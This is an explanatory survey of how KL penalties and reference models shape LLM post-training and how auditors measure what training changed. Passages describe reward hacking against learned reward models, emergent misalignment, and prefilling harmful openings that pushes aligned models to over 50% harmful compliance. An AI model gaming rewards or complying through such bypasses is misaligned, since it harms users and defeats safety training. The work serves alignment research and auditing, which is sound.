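### How DPO builds the reference into its loss

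DPO computes no KL penalty, but it depends on the reference model just as much. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, traces how the method follows from the formula for the optimum. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But a comparison between two responses to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards, and $Z(x)$ cancels. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for one pair is

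$$L=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training starts with the model equal to the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the predicted chance of preferring the right response is one half, however likely either response was to begin with. What lowers the loss is change relative to the reference.

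This loss can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose we start from the reference model in the worked example, with $\beta=1$ and a single pair in the data, in which raters preferred C to A. Training then cuts A from 0.70 to 0.07 and C from 0.05 to 0.025. C is now half as likely as before, yet the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18 because A fell by a larger factor. All the lost probability goes to B, which rises to about 0.9 even though it isn't in the data. The optimum of the KL-regularised objective would not look like this, but a loss computed on a fixed set of pairs has no term that directly prevents it.

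Researchers sometimes use $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to recover the reward a DPO model implicitly learned. This works only if $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model used in training. If an auditor uses the base model instead, the result mixes the effects of preference training with those of the earlier imitation stage.

### Which model the penalty refers to

The reference is usually the model after imitation training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as the common choice in RLHF. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the same setup in *InfAlign*, but they call the imitation-trained model the "base policy", which is easy to confuse with the pretrained base model. They argue that the penalty helps the model keep the core abilities of the imitation-trained model, which is already an assistant, while it learns the behavior that is rewarded.

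A model can be close to the imitation-trained model and still far from the base model, because KL divergences don't add up along a path. Suppose a type of response has a probability of one in a million under the base model, 5% after imitation, and 50% after reinforcement learning. Imitation moved the model 0.49 nats and reinforcement learning moved it 0.83, but the final model's divergence from the base model is 6.2 nats, nearly five times the sum.

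DeepSeek's R1-Zero is an exception, since its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base without first training it to imitate demonstrations. Its first reference was therefore a base model, but one that had already been trained on some assistant output. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the data as a whole included a great deal of worked reasoning.

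R1-Zero's penalty was also very weak. The coefficient was 0.001, and a correct answer earned 1 point more than a wrong one. With these values, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$. The exact figure isn't meaningful, because the training algorithm rescales rewards within each group of responses, but a penalty this weak could not have made the model prefer a familiar wrong answer to a correct one.

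#### When the reference moves

R1-Zero's developers also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. By the end of the 10,400-step training run, the penalty tied the model to a version of itself at most 400 steps old. They explain that a reasoning model can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that as training goes on, the penalty can come to dominate the loss, and the policy almost stops changing. To fix this, the researchers copied a recent policy into the reference and restarted the optimiser.

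If every round reaches its optimum and $\beta$ stays fixed, the policy after $m$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{mr/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original reference model. A single round with a penalty of $\beta/m$ would produce the same policy. In the worked example, four rounds at $\beta=1$ therefore give the same result as one round at $\beta=0.25$.

| Round | Probability of C | KL from current reference | KL from original reference |
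|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 88.8% | 0.49 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 98.6% | 0.08 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 2.98 |

If a training log recorded only the divergence from the current reference, the recorded values would never exceed 0.68 nats and would shrink each round, even as the model moved further from where it started.

Resetting the reference has an effect beyond lowering $\beta$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared it with a schedule that keeps the original reference and divides $\beta$ by the round number. The two methods have the same optimum in each round if the earlier rounds converged. The schedule did better than a fixed $\beta$, but resetting did better still, so real training evidently doesn't reach that optimum. The paper suggests that resetting keeps the policy near a region where the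 reward model had already proved reliable.

### Training prompts and imperfect training

The objective averages the penalty over the prompts in the training set. If a developer trains only on mathematics, the objective does not penalize changes in how the model answers medical questions. Those answers may change anyway, because the same parameters produce the model's answers in both subjects.

Training may also stop well short of the optimum, or the optimum may be a distribution that no network of that size can represent, as Korbak and colleagues note. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early experiment, varied the penalty and scored the results with a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for what people really want. At any divergence from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made training level off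 sooner, much as stopping early would have. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings, but if it holds more widely, the divergence reached describes a model better than the $\beta$ its developers chose.

The effect of a KL penalty also depends on how it is implemented. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a flaw in a widely used estimate of the KL divergence. When a token has become much less likely under the current policy than under the reference, the estimate can push its probability back up with an almost unlimited weight, which makes training noisy and unstable. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the older algorithm PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, so long responses accumulate a larger total penalty, which may discourage long reasoning. The newer GRPO, which scores each response against others drawn for the same question, adds the penalty to the loss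 separately. The same $\beta$ can therefore keep a model closer to the reference under one algorithm than under the other.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that even a very small KL divergence keeps a model safe. The paper treats the reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rarer than ordinary ones but not exponentially rarer, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward with a KL divergence close to zero while being no more useful than the reference model.

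A policy can gain a lot of reward with little KL divergence by doing something strange very rarely. Suppose the reference model gives a certain nonsense response once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. A policy that gives this response once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains about 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of 0.006 nats. This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, since almost every response is unchanged, but the large gain in reward comes without any improvement in what users get.

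Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs that would score highly. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its responses would have diverged from the reference model by about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, too little to be useful as an exploit. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, the theorems instead imply that relaxing the penalty makes the model more useful without limit. The researchers doubted that real errors are independent. They also noted that low-divergence exploits are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training might never find those exploits.

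Much of the field has since moved to rewards that can't have heavy tails. R1-Zero's accuracy reward was either 0 or 1, and a reward with a fixed maximum prevents the catastrophe that Kwa and colleagues described. Learned reward models are still used for tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer, and they remain exploitable. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training with them led to reward hacking.

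### Recipes without a penalty

By 2025 some developers had stopped using the penalty for reasoning models. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction isn't necessary. The system raised the Qwen2.5-32B base model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from near zero to 50%. The researchers measured the effects of five other changes, added one at a time, but didn't test the removal of the penalty separately. The result therefore shows that training can work without the penalty but not whether removing it helped.

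DAPO still limits how fast the policy changes, but not how much it can change over the whole of training. It stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 28% since the latest batch of responses. Because that limit is relative to a recent policy, the increases can compound across batches. A token could go from one in a million to one half in 54 batches if every batch pushed it to the limit.

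Training methods published in 2026 differ in whether they apply a KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* observes that when $\beta$ is zero, the objective makes no reference to the base model. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) trained a small open model to control simulated robots with $\beta$ at zero. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a KL term in the printed loss for its tool-use recipe but sets the coefficient to 0.0, so the equation alone is misleading. By contrast, the safety-training method in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) keeps a penalty to prevent excessive drift from an earlier policy.

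Many people who keep the KL penalty do so more for stability than to stay close to the pretrained model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made a GRPO baseline collapse on tasks with rare rewards, with errors rising during training. Those models started from random parameters, so they had no pretrained behaviour to preserve, and the penalty was measured against the snapshot that had produced the latest data. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that a coefficient of 0.005 moderately reduced collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned from its own confidence. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that 0.0001 was enough to prevent collapse in a model learning spatial reasoning from video. A coefficient that small can stabilise training without keeping the final model close to the initial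 one.

The strength of the KL penalty can also vary by subject within one model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a single stage of reinforcement learning that covers reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. The paper reports that the best strength varied by domain, and that a weak penalty or none at all could work better for mathematics. A model trained this way may stay close to its reference in conversation and move far from it in mathematics, so an auditor would learn very little from being told only that it was trained with a KL penalty.

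### Staying close without a penalty

A model trained without the penalty does not necessarily move far from where it started. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning that used a simple right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a separate robot model on picking up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning changed the models less than imitation did, and the models kept more of their earlier abilities.

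The researchers attribute this to sampling. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, which are likely under the current policy because they were sampled from it. In imitation, it trains on text from elsewhere, which may be very unlike anything it would write. To test whether learning from mistakes explained the difference instead, they ran four methods on the chemistry questions. The two that trained on the model's own responses stayed close to the starting model, and the two that trained on outside responses moved further from it, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

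A theorem supports the explanation in a simplified setting. If rewards are 0 or 1, sampling from a model and keeping only the successes gives the always-successful distribution closest to that model in KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the available successful policy closest to the starting model. One condition is that the set of possible policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies is also available, and neural networks don't generally satisfy it. When the theorem applies, training with no KL penalty and training with a vanishingly small one both reach the starting model conditioned on success.

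Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because of the distribution it trains toward, not because of the algorithm itself. In a small image-classification task, the researchers could calculate the labels that solved the task with the least divergence. A network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

Their results also show that divergence on training prompts carries information about change elsewhere, at least for abilities such as general knowledge and coding. The divergence on the new task predicted how much the models lost on unrelated benchmarks, explaining 96% of the variation in the small task and 71% in the language models. The best predictor was the divergence with the starting model as the first argument; the usual penalty puts it second. The size of the parameter change was a much weaker predictor, explaining 34% to 58%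 of the variation in the small task. The experiments didn't test whether divergence also predicts changes in character, such as a new willingness to deceive.

Shenfeld and colleagues started from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which they call the base model even though it had already been through post-training. Their results are therefore about staying near an existing assistant. They also say the pattern is untested at frontier scale.

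Nor does "closest" have to mean "close". *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives the policy with the least divergence for any chosen success rate: scale up all the successful responses by one factor and scale down all the failures by another. If the starting model succeeds with probability $z$ and the trained model with probability $\alpha$, the divergence is

$$D_{\min}=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{z}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-z}$$

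R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. That required an average divergence from the starting model of at least 0.96 nats on those questions. The actual divergence may well be much larger, since the model also learned to write far longer responses. The minimum is higher when the starting model is worse at the task. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, any policy that always solves it must diverge by at least 6.9 nats.

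## Measuring how far the outputs moved

To measure how far an aligned model moved from its comparison checkpoint, one can run both models and compare the probabilities they assign to the same text. A formula can give only the smallest divergence that a rise in accuracy requires.

### Scoring a response token by token

The comparison uses a prompt and a response, usually one that the aligned model wrote. At each position in the response, both models assign a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the response so far, and the divergence between the two distributions is recorded. The base model generates no text in this procedure, so at position 50 it predicts what follows the first 49 tokens of the aligned model's response, including tokens it would hardly ever have generated itself.

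The token divergences add up to the divergence for the whole response. With $P$ for the aligned model, $Q$ for the base model and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the response before position $t$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, includes the proof. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is a sum, which we can average term by term. We can estimate the divergence for one prompt by sampling many responses from the aligned model, adding up the token divergences along each, and averaging the totals.

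### Choices that change the result

The formula holds only for responses sampled from $P$. Scoring the aligned model's responses measures how much the base model would have to change to write like the assistant, and the result is barely affected by behaviour that training removed. Suppose the base model gives harmful answers 5% of the time, and training cuts that to one in a million without changing the relative odds of the other responses. The aligned model's divergence from the base model is only 0.05 nats. The divergence in the other direction, measured on the base model's responses, is 0.49 nats because that sample includes harmful answers. An auditor who wants to know what safety training removed should score the base model's responses as well.

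Some researchers replace KL divergence with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each model's distribution is from the average of the two and takes the mean of the results. It is the same in both directions and can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. But the ceiling also hides the size of the largest changes. If training raises a token's probability from 1% to 99%, with one alternative token taking the rest, the KL divergence is 4.5 nats and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.64. If the token starts at one in a million instead, the KL divergence rises to 13.6 nats, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only to 0.67. Ordinary Jensen–Shannon values at each position also don't add up to the divergence for the whole response.

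The next choice is whether to compare full distributions or only the tokens a model could produce under its sampling settings. With top-p sampling at 0.7, the sampler keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 70%, discards the others and rescales. Suppose the base model gives a token 75% and the aligned model gives it 99%. Truncation leaves that token as the only option in both models, so the divergence is zero. The divergence between the full distributions is about 0.24 nats, assuming there is only one alternative token. *Sparse but Critical* used truncated distributions for its main results and found much the same pattern when it repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions.

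The choice of prompts can matter more than any of this. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which describes a method for training reasoning models to think about safety, compares a safety-trained model with its base model on two sets of prompts. The divergence was high throughout the response on safety prompts and very low on general prompts.

### What reasoning training changed

The Qwen team compared Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained base model, with two models trained from it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One was trained with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe based on GRPO. The team sampled 32 responses to each problem in the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and also scored the trained models' responses under the base model.

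On the 2024 problems, divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions in the DAPO model's responses and more than 98% in SimpleRL's. The DAPO model had also improved more, from 8% accuracy to 45%, compared with 26% for SimpleRL. Even without a KL penalty, most of the DAPO model's token distributions barely changed, as one would expect from the results of Shenfeld and colleagues.

Imitation changed the outputs far more than reinforcement learning did. When the researchers fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they found many more positions with a large divergence, spread over the entire response. In a separate comparison with equal data and training steps, imitation also changed the parameters about 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports a similar contrast between GRPO and imitation, using a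 test based on how the base model ranks each token. So whether post-training changes only a few tokens depends on the kind of post-training.

At positions where reinforcement learning did change the distribution substantially, it mostly promoted tokens that were already likely under the base model. The DAPO model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. The base model had given that token less than a 1% chance in only about 5% of cases, and almost never in the comparison with SimpleRL. The researchers think these rare promotions may still matter, since DAPO, the stronger model, made more of them. The DAPO model also overrode some predictions to which the base model had given high probability.

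Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, found a similar pattern after a different kind of training. In on-policy distillation, a small model writes responses and learns from the probabilities that a larger model gives to each token. Shao, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on hard mathematics, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, and compared the probabilities that the small model gave to 1.84 million tokens before and after training. The probability rose or fell by more than one nat, a factor of about 2.7, for 8.5% of the tokens written by the trained model and 7.1% of those written by the base model. These figures cover only the token written at each position, so we can't read them as KL divergences.

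### Swapping tokens between the models

A count of changed tokens doesn't show whether those tokens matter. To test this, the Qwen researchers let one model write the response and had the other supply the next token wherever the two diverged by more than a set threshold. After a fixed number of interventions, the first model finished the response alone. The table gives the number of interventions needed to bring the first model to roughly the other's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems. These counts exclude interventions in which both models chose the same token.

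| Main writer | Model supplying tokens | Tokens swapped per response | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On the 2025 problems, swapping in 13 tokens from SimpleRL raised the base model's accuracy from about 5% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's own score. Accuracy changed measurably after the first few swaps and gradually as more were made, so the gains came from many token choices.

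The swaps that helped the base model are the stronger evidence for the small-edit view, because improving a long solution is harder than damaging one. A slightly unusual word may be enough to damage a solution, even when a human reader would find it interchangeable with the original. The base model matched SimpleRL with help on only 4% of its tokens, so it must already have had most of the mathematical skill those solutions needed.

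But those 38 tokens came from the trained model, which the procedure uses at every position to decide where to intervene and to choose the replacement. The result therefore shows that the two models share most of their abilities, but not whether any prompt could have led the base model to make equally good choices by itself.

These results are about training for reasoning, tested on mathematics and science questions. The researchers did not study safety training, and a model can gain 17 points in mathematics without learning anything about what to refuse.

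### Earlier comparisons of chat models

The best-known token comparison for alignment proper is an older paper, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat write its most likely response to each of 1,000 prompts, then checked where each token ranked in the base model's predictions. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The researchers called a position "shifted" if its token ranked lower than third. In each of three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, only 5–7% of positions had shifted.

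The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", along with words that begin refusals and warnings. Words that carried the factual content of an answer were mostly unshifted. The models differed most near the start of the response, and after about five tokens the assistant's token was on average among the base model's top five. Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis and based a prompting method called URIAL on it.

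The 78% agreement between a chat model and its own base model can't by itself show that alignment changed little, because models agree on many tokens whatever their training. Once a word has begun, for example, the rest of it is often obvious. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and a 1.5-billion-parameter base model. The two agreed on roughly 70% of tokens in mathematics and science problems, even though the large model is not a slight edit of the small one.

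The ranking test also misses some changes. A token whose probability rises from 40% to 99% may already have been the base model's top-ranked token, in which case the test shows no change. And because the base model predicts each token from the assistant's answer so far, the test counts it as agreeing when it merely continues the assistant's style.

In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) had a base model generate the text, with a much smaller aligned model supplying a word whenever the base model was uncertain about the next token. When the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model assisted Llama-2-70B in this way, average accuracy on 11 benchmarks rose from 34% for the base model alone to 58%, slightly above the 57% of the full-size chat model. The small chat model scored 42% alone and supplied only about a tenth of the tokens. Some of the gain comes from getting the base model to answer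 the question at all, which is a real effect of post-training but doesn't require new knowledge.

In these models, alignment mostly changed outputs where the base model had no strong preference. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama-2-70B gave its top choice less than a 50% chance at only 11% of positions, but those positions included more than 80% of its disagreements with the chat model. The DAPO model also changed confident predictions, which suggests that reinforcement learning for reasoning can override the base model's strong preferences too.

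Reasoning models are also an exception to the pattern of differences fading as a response goes on. Li and colleagues found that disagreement between a large reasoning model and a small base model fell to about 20% early in the response, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. Disagreement was highest at the start of sentences, where the reasoning model wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The difference in size could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model disagreed with the large one much less.

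### Safety training and the first few tokens

The concentration near the start has practical consequences for safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used a jailbroken version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, they then measured the KL divergence between the aligned and base versions at each token of those answers. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment.

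The aligned models would almost never have written these answers, so adding up the values doesn't give the divergence of their normal behaviour. The test measures what an aligned model would do if it had already begun to comply. After the first few tokens, its predictions were much closer to the base model's.

Two experiments confirmed that the opening of a response matters. When the researchers started the base models' responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 69% to 2% for Llama and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. The base models could already continue a refusal once it had been started for them. Starting the aligned models' responses with the opening tokens of a harmful answer raised the share of harmful responses from near zero to more than 50% as the opening grew longer.

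Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example refusals don't begin by complying and then change course. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what would follow. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument. Text usually continues as it began, so once a refusal has started, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, which leaves little for training to correct there.

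By 2026 researchers had found the same pattern in other kinds of model, and several ways to avoid it. *A2D* (2025) reports it in diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a response in any order. The divergence was large in the first steps of generation and faded afterwards. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe responses nearly three times as much as ordinary DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens. The safety-trained reasoning model in *SAVeR$^2$* also diverged from its base model well beyond the opening. Shallowness therefore results from particular training methods, and an auditor has to test for it in each model.

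The choice of checkpoint also affects these profiles. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses each request before deciding how to respond. The aligned model diverged throughout the assessment from an unaligned model that uses the same format, most strongly around the decision, and the divergence shrank steadily afterwards. It diverged sharply from the base model at the first token and never reconverged, because the base model starts answering immediately. The comparison with the base model therefore combines the effects of the safety behaviour and the change of format.

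A small divergence late in a harmful answer also doesn't mean that the aligned model no longer represents the harm internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful and harmless text became easier to tell apart from a model's internal activations as the response grew longer, which output probabilities alone would not have shown. This result depended on inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn.

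### A sparse edit can be a large one

Suppose an assistant writes a response of 1,000 tokens. Its distribution is identical to the base model's at 980 positions and diverges by one nat at each of the other 20. By token count, 98% of the response is unchanged, and the average divergence is only 0.02 nats per token. But the total divergence is 20 nats, which means a typical response is about $e^{20}$, or 485 million, times as probable under the assistant as under the base model.

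Supporters of the small-edit view can cite the 98%, and supporters of the new-policy view can cite the 485 million. Both figures correctly describe the same edit, which is sparse when measured by token and large when measured by response.

The same arithmetic applies to the token swaps. If the base model had given each of SimpleRL's 38 tokens a one-in-three chance, each choice would have been ordinary for it, but it would have made all 38 unaided only about once in $10^{18}$ attempts. It doesn't have to make those exact choices to solve a problem, since it solves 8% of the problems without help.

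A large divergence can exaggerate the change in what users get. In the invented example, all 20 nats could come from a preference for "So" over "Thus". By the minimum-divergence formula, SimpleRL's improvement from 8% to 26% accuracy required only about 0.13 nats. Any divergence beyond that came from changes that weren't needed to reach the higher score.

Total divergence also grows with response length. If one response diverges by 20 nats, a response ten times as long with equally dense edits diverges by 200 nats, so a model that merely writes more can seem to have changed more. An auditor should report the share of positions where divergence exceeds a stated threshold, the total divergence per response and the typical response length. These measurements don't show whether the changes matter. Testing that requires an intervention such as token swapping, or a comparison of what the responses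 accomplish.

### Amplifying the difference

Some changes are so rare that ordinary sampling would miss them. In 2025 Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposed exaggerating whatever a round of training had changed, a method now called logit-difference amplification. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. At each step, the method computes

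$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}})$$

and samples the next token from the result. With $\alpha$ at zero this is the trained model, and larger values push it further in the direction in which training had moved it.

Small changes in token probabilities compound over a response. Suppose training raised the log-probability of each of 20 tokens in a harmful answer by one nat. With $\alpha=0.3$, amplification adds another 0.3 nats per token, or 6 nats in total, which makes the answer about 400 times as likely before the probabilities are rescaled.

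Goodfire's main result was about that size. Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, to produce a mild case of emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples). The researchers then asked the model an unrelated question about a troubled marriage. About 1 in 10,000 ordinary responses was harmful. With $\alpha=0.3$, the rate rose to 1 in 30, and the harmful answers were still coherent.

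The "before" model in this experiment was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which is already an assistant. The amplified difference therefore shows what the medical fine-tune added, not how Meta's post-training had changed the pretrained model. Goodfire made a similar choice in a test on OLMo 2 1B, using the model just before its final stage of reinforcement learning as the baseline. The baseline refused a particular mildly harmful request in all 50,000 samples, while the finished model complied with it about once in 100. After 5% of the training run, ordinary sampling still produced no compliant responses, but amplified sampling produced one in 25.

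Setting the amplification strength $\alpha$ too high produces nonsense, and the usable range depends on how far apart the models are. The OLMo test used $\alpha = 20$. Goodfire also warns that the method finds behaviours but doesn't measure how common they are, since it makes them more frequent by design.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) has since introduced a way to estimate the real rate. The paper studies fine-tunes that make a failure rarer, such as one that teaches Qwen3-8B to compare passwords and other secrets in code without leaking information through timing. The method reverses the fine-tune's changes, going past the starting model until the failure becomes common, and counts failures there. It then uses the token probabilities of the failed responses to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as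 the reversal is weakened, and extrapolates back to the fine-tuned model. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling.

The same $\alpha$ represents a different amount of change for each fine-tune, so KL divergence from the starting model was a better common scale. When six fine-tunes of one model were tested on the same prompt and failure, their curves of failure rate against KL divergence roughly coincided.

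Some changes are so faint that amplified sampling makes the text incoherent before it reveals them. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids sampling and looks for tokens whose logits rise repeatedly on ordinary text. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking, for example, may favour the word "cake" even in passages on other subjects. In models with deliberately implanted biases, one pass of this kind found tokens related to about a third of the biases. Such small changes would barely raise the KL divergence. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand becomes 100 times as likely but adds less than 0.0005 nats.

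## Measuring how much information post-training adds

The distance between two models' outputs shows how differently they write, but not how much information training had to add to cause the difference. Even a one-line prompt can change every word of a response. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the added information directly, by counting the examples, parameters or bits needed to turn a base model into a useful assistant.

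### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023), which is that a language model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Their evidence was that 1,000 carefully chosen examples turned a pretrained model into a strong instruction follower.

Two other kinds of result seemed to support the hypothesis. LoRA, a widely used fine-tuning method, freezes the model's own parameters and trains a small set of added ones, often less than 1% of the total. Lin and colleagues' URIAL used a well-designed prompt to get a base model to follow instructions without changing any parameters.

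Most of this early evidence came from chat, where style counts for a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used benchmarks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step question answering. Scores followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in examples multiplied the score by roughly the same factor. If the models had needed to learn only the right format, the scores would probably have leveled off early.

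The researchers also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. On GSM8K's test problems, the LIMA copy scored 14.7% and the GSM8K copy scored 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84% of the time and the GSM8K copy's less than 1%. A judge that responds to chat style can therefore give a very misleading measure of how much a model has learned.

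Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that better reasoning drove the gains. Their correlations support this only weakly, because they come from just four levels of training, and total mistakes in maths correlated only slightly more with reasoning errors ($r^2=0.98$) than with formatting errors (0.93). The researchers also acknowledge that the models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had.

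Another of their experiments shows how easily the two explanations can be confused. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's knowledge cutoff. The base model scored 8% on the direct questions, and a version trained on multi-step questions that contained no information about those events scored 32%. The 24-point gain can't come from new knowledge of the events, so it must come from better use of what the model already knew or could guess.

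Lambert favours the elicitation theory but also considers the original hypothesis incomplete. In the Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he discusses the counterargument that post-training teaches specific skills, and cites OpenMathInstruct 2, a maths dataset on which performance kept improving up to 14.3 million examples. He nevertheless gives about 1 million prompts as a rough industry norm for excellent instruction tuning.

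### The shortest program that reaches a target score

Part of this dispute is about what "knowledge" and "ability" mean. If a model reaches 47% after 1,000 examples and more after 7,500, one person can say that it already knew most of the mathematics and another that training taught it some. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces both terms with a quantity measured in bits.

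They define a task $T$ by a set of inputs, the probability of each input, and a function that scores an answer. For grade-school maths, the inputs are word problems and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. If the program can also read a model's weights $\theta$ for free, the conditional complexity is

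$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is program $P$ with access to those weights. The information the model contains about the task is the length that access to the weights saves:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$$

On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without the pretrained model but only a short one with it. The researchers plot the program length needed to reach each score and leave the reader to judge what counts as short.

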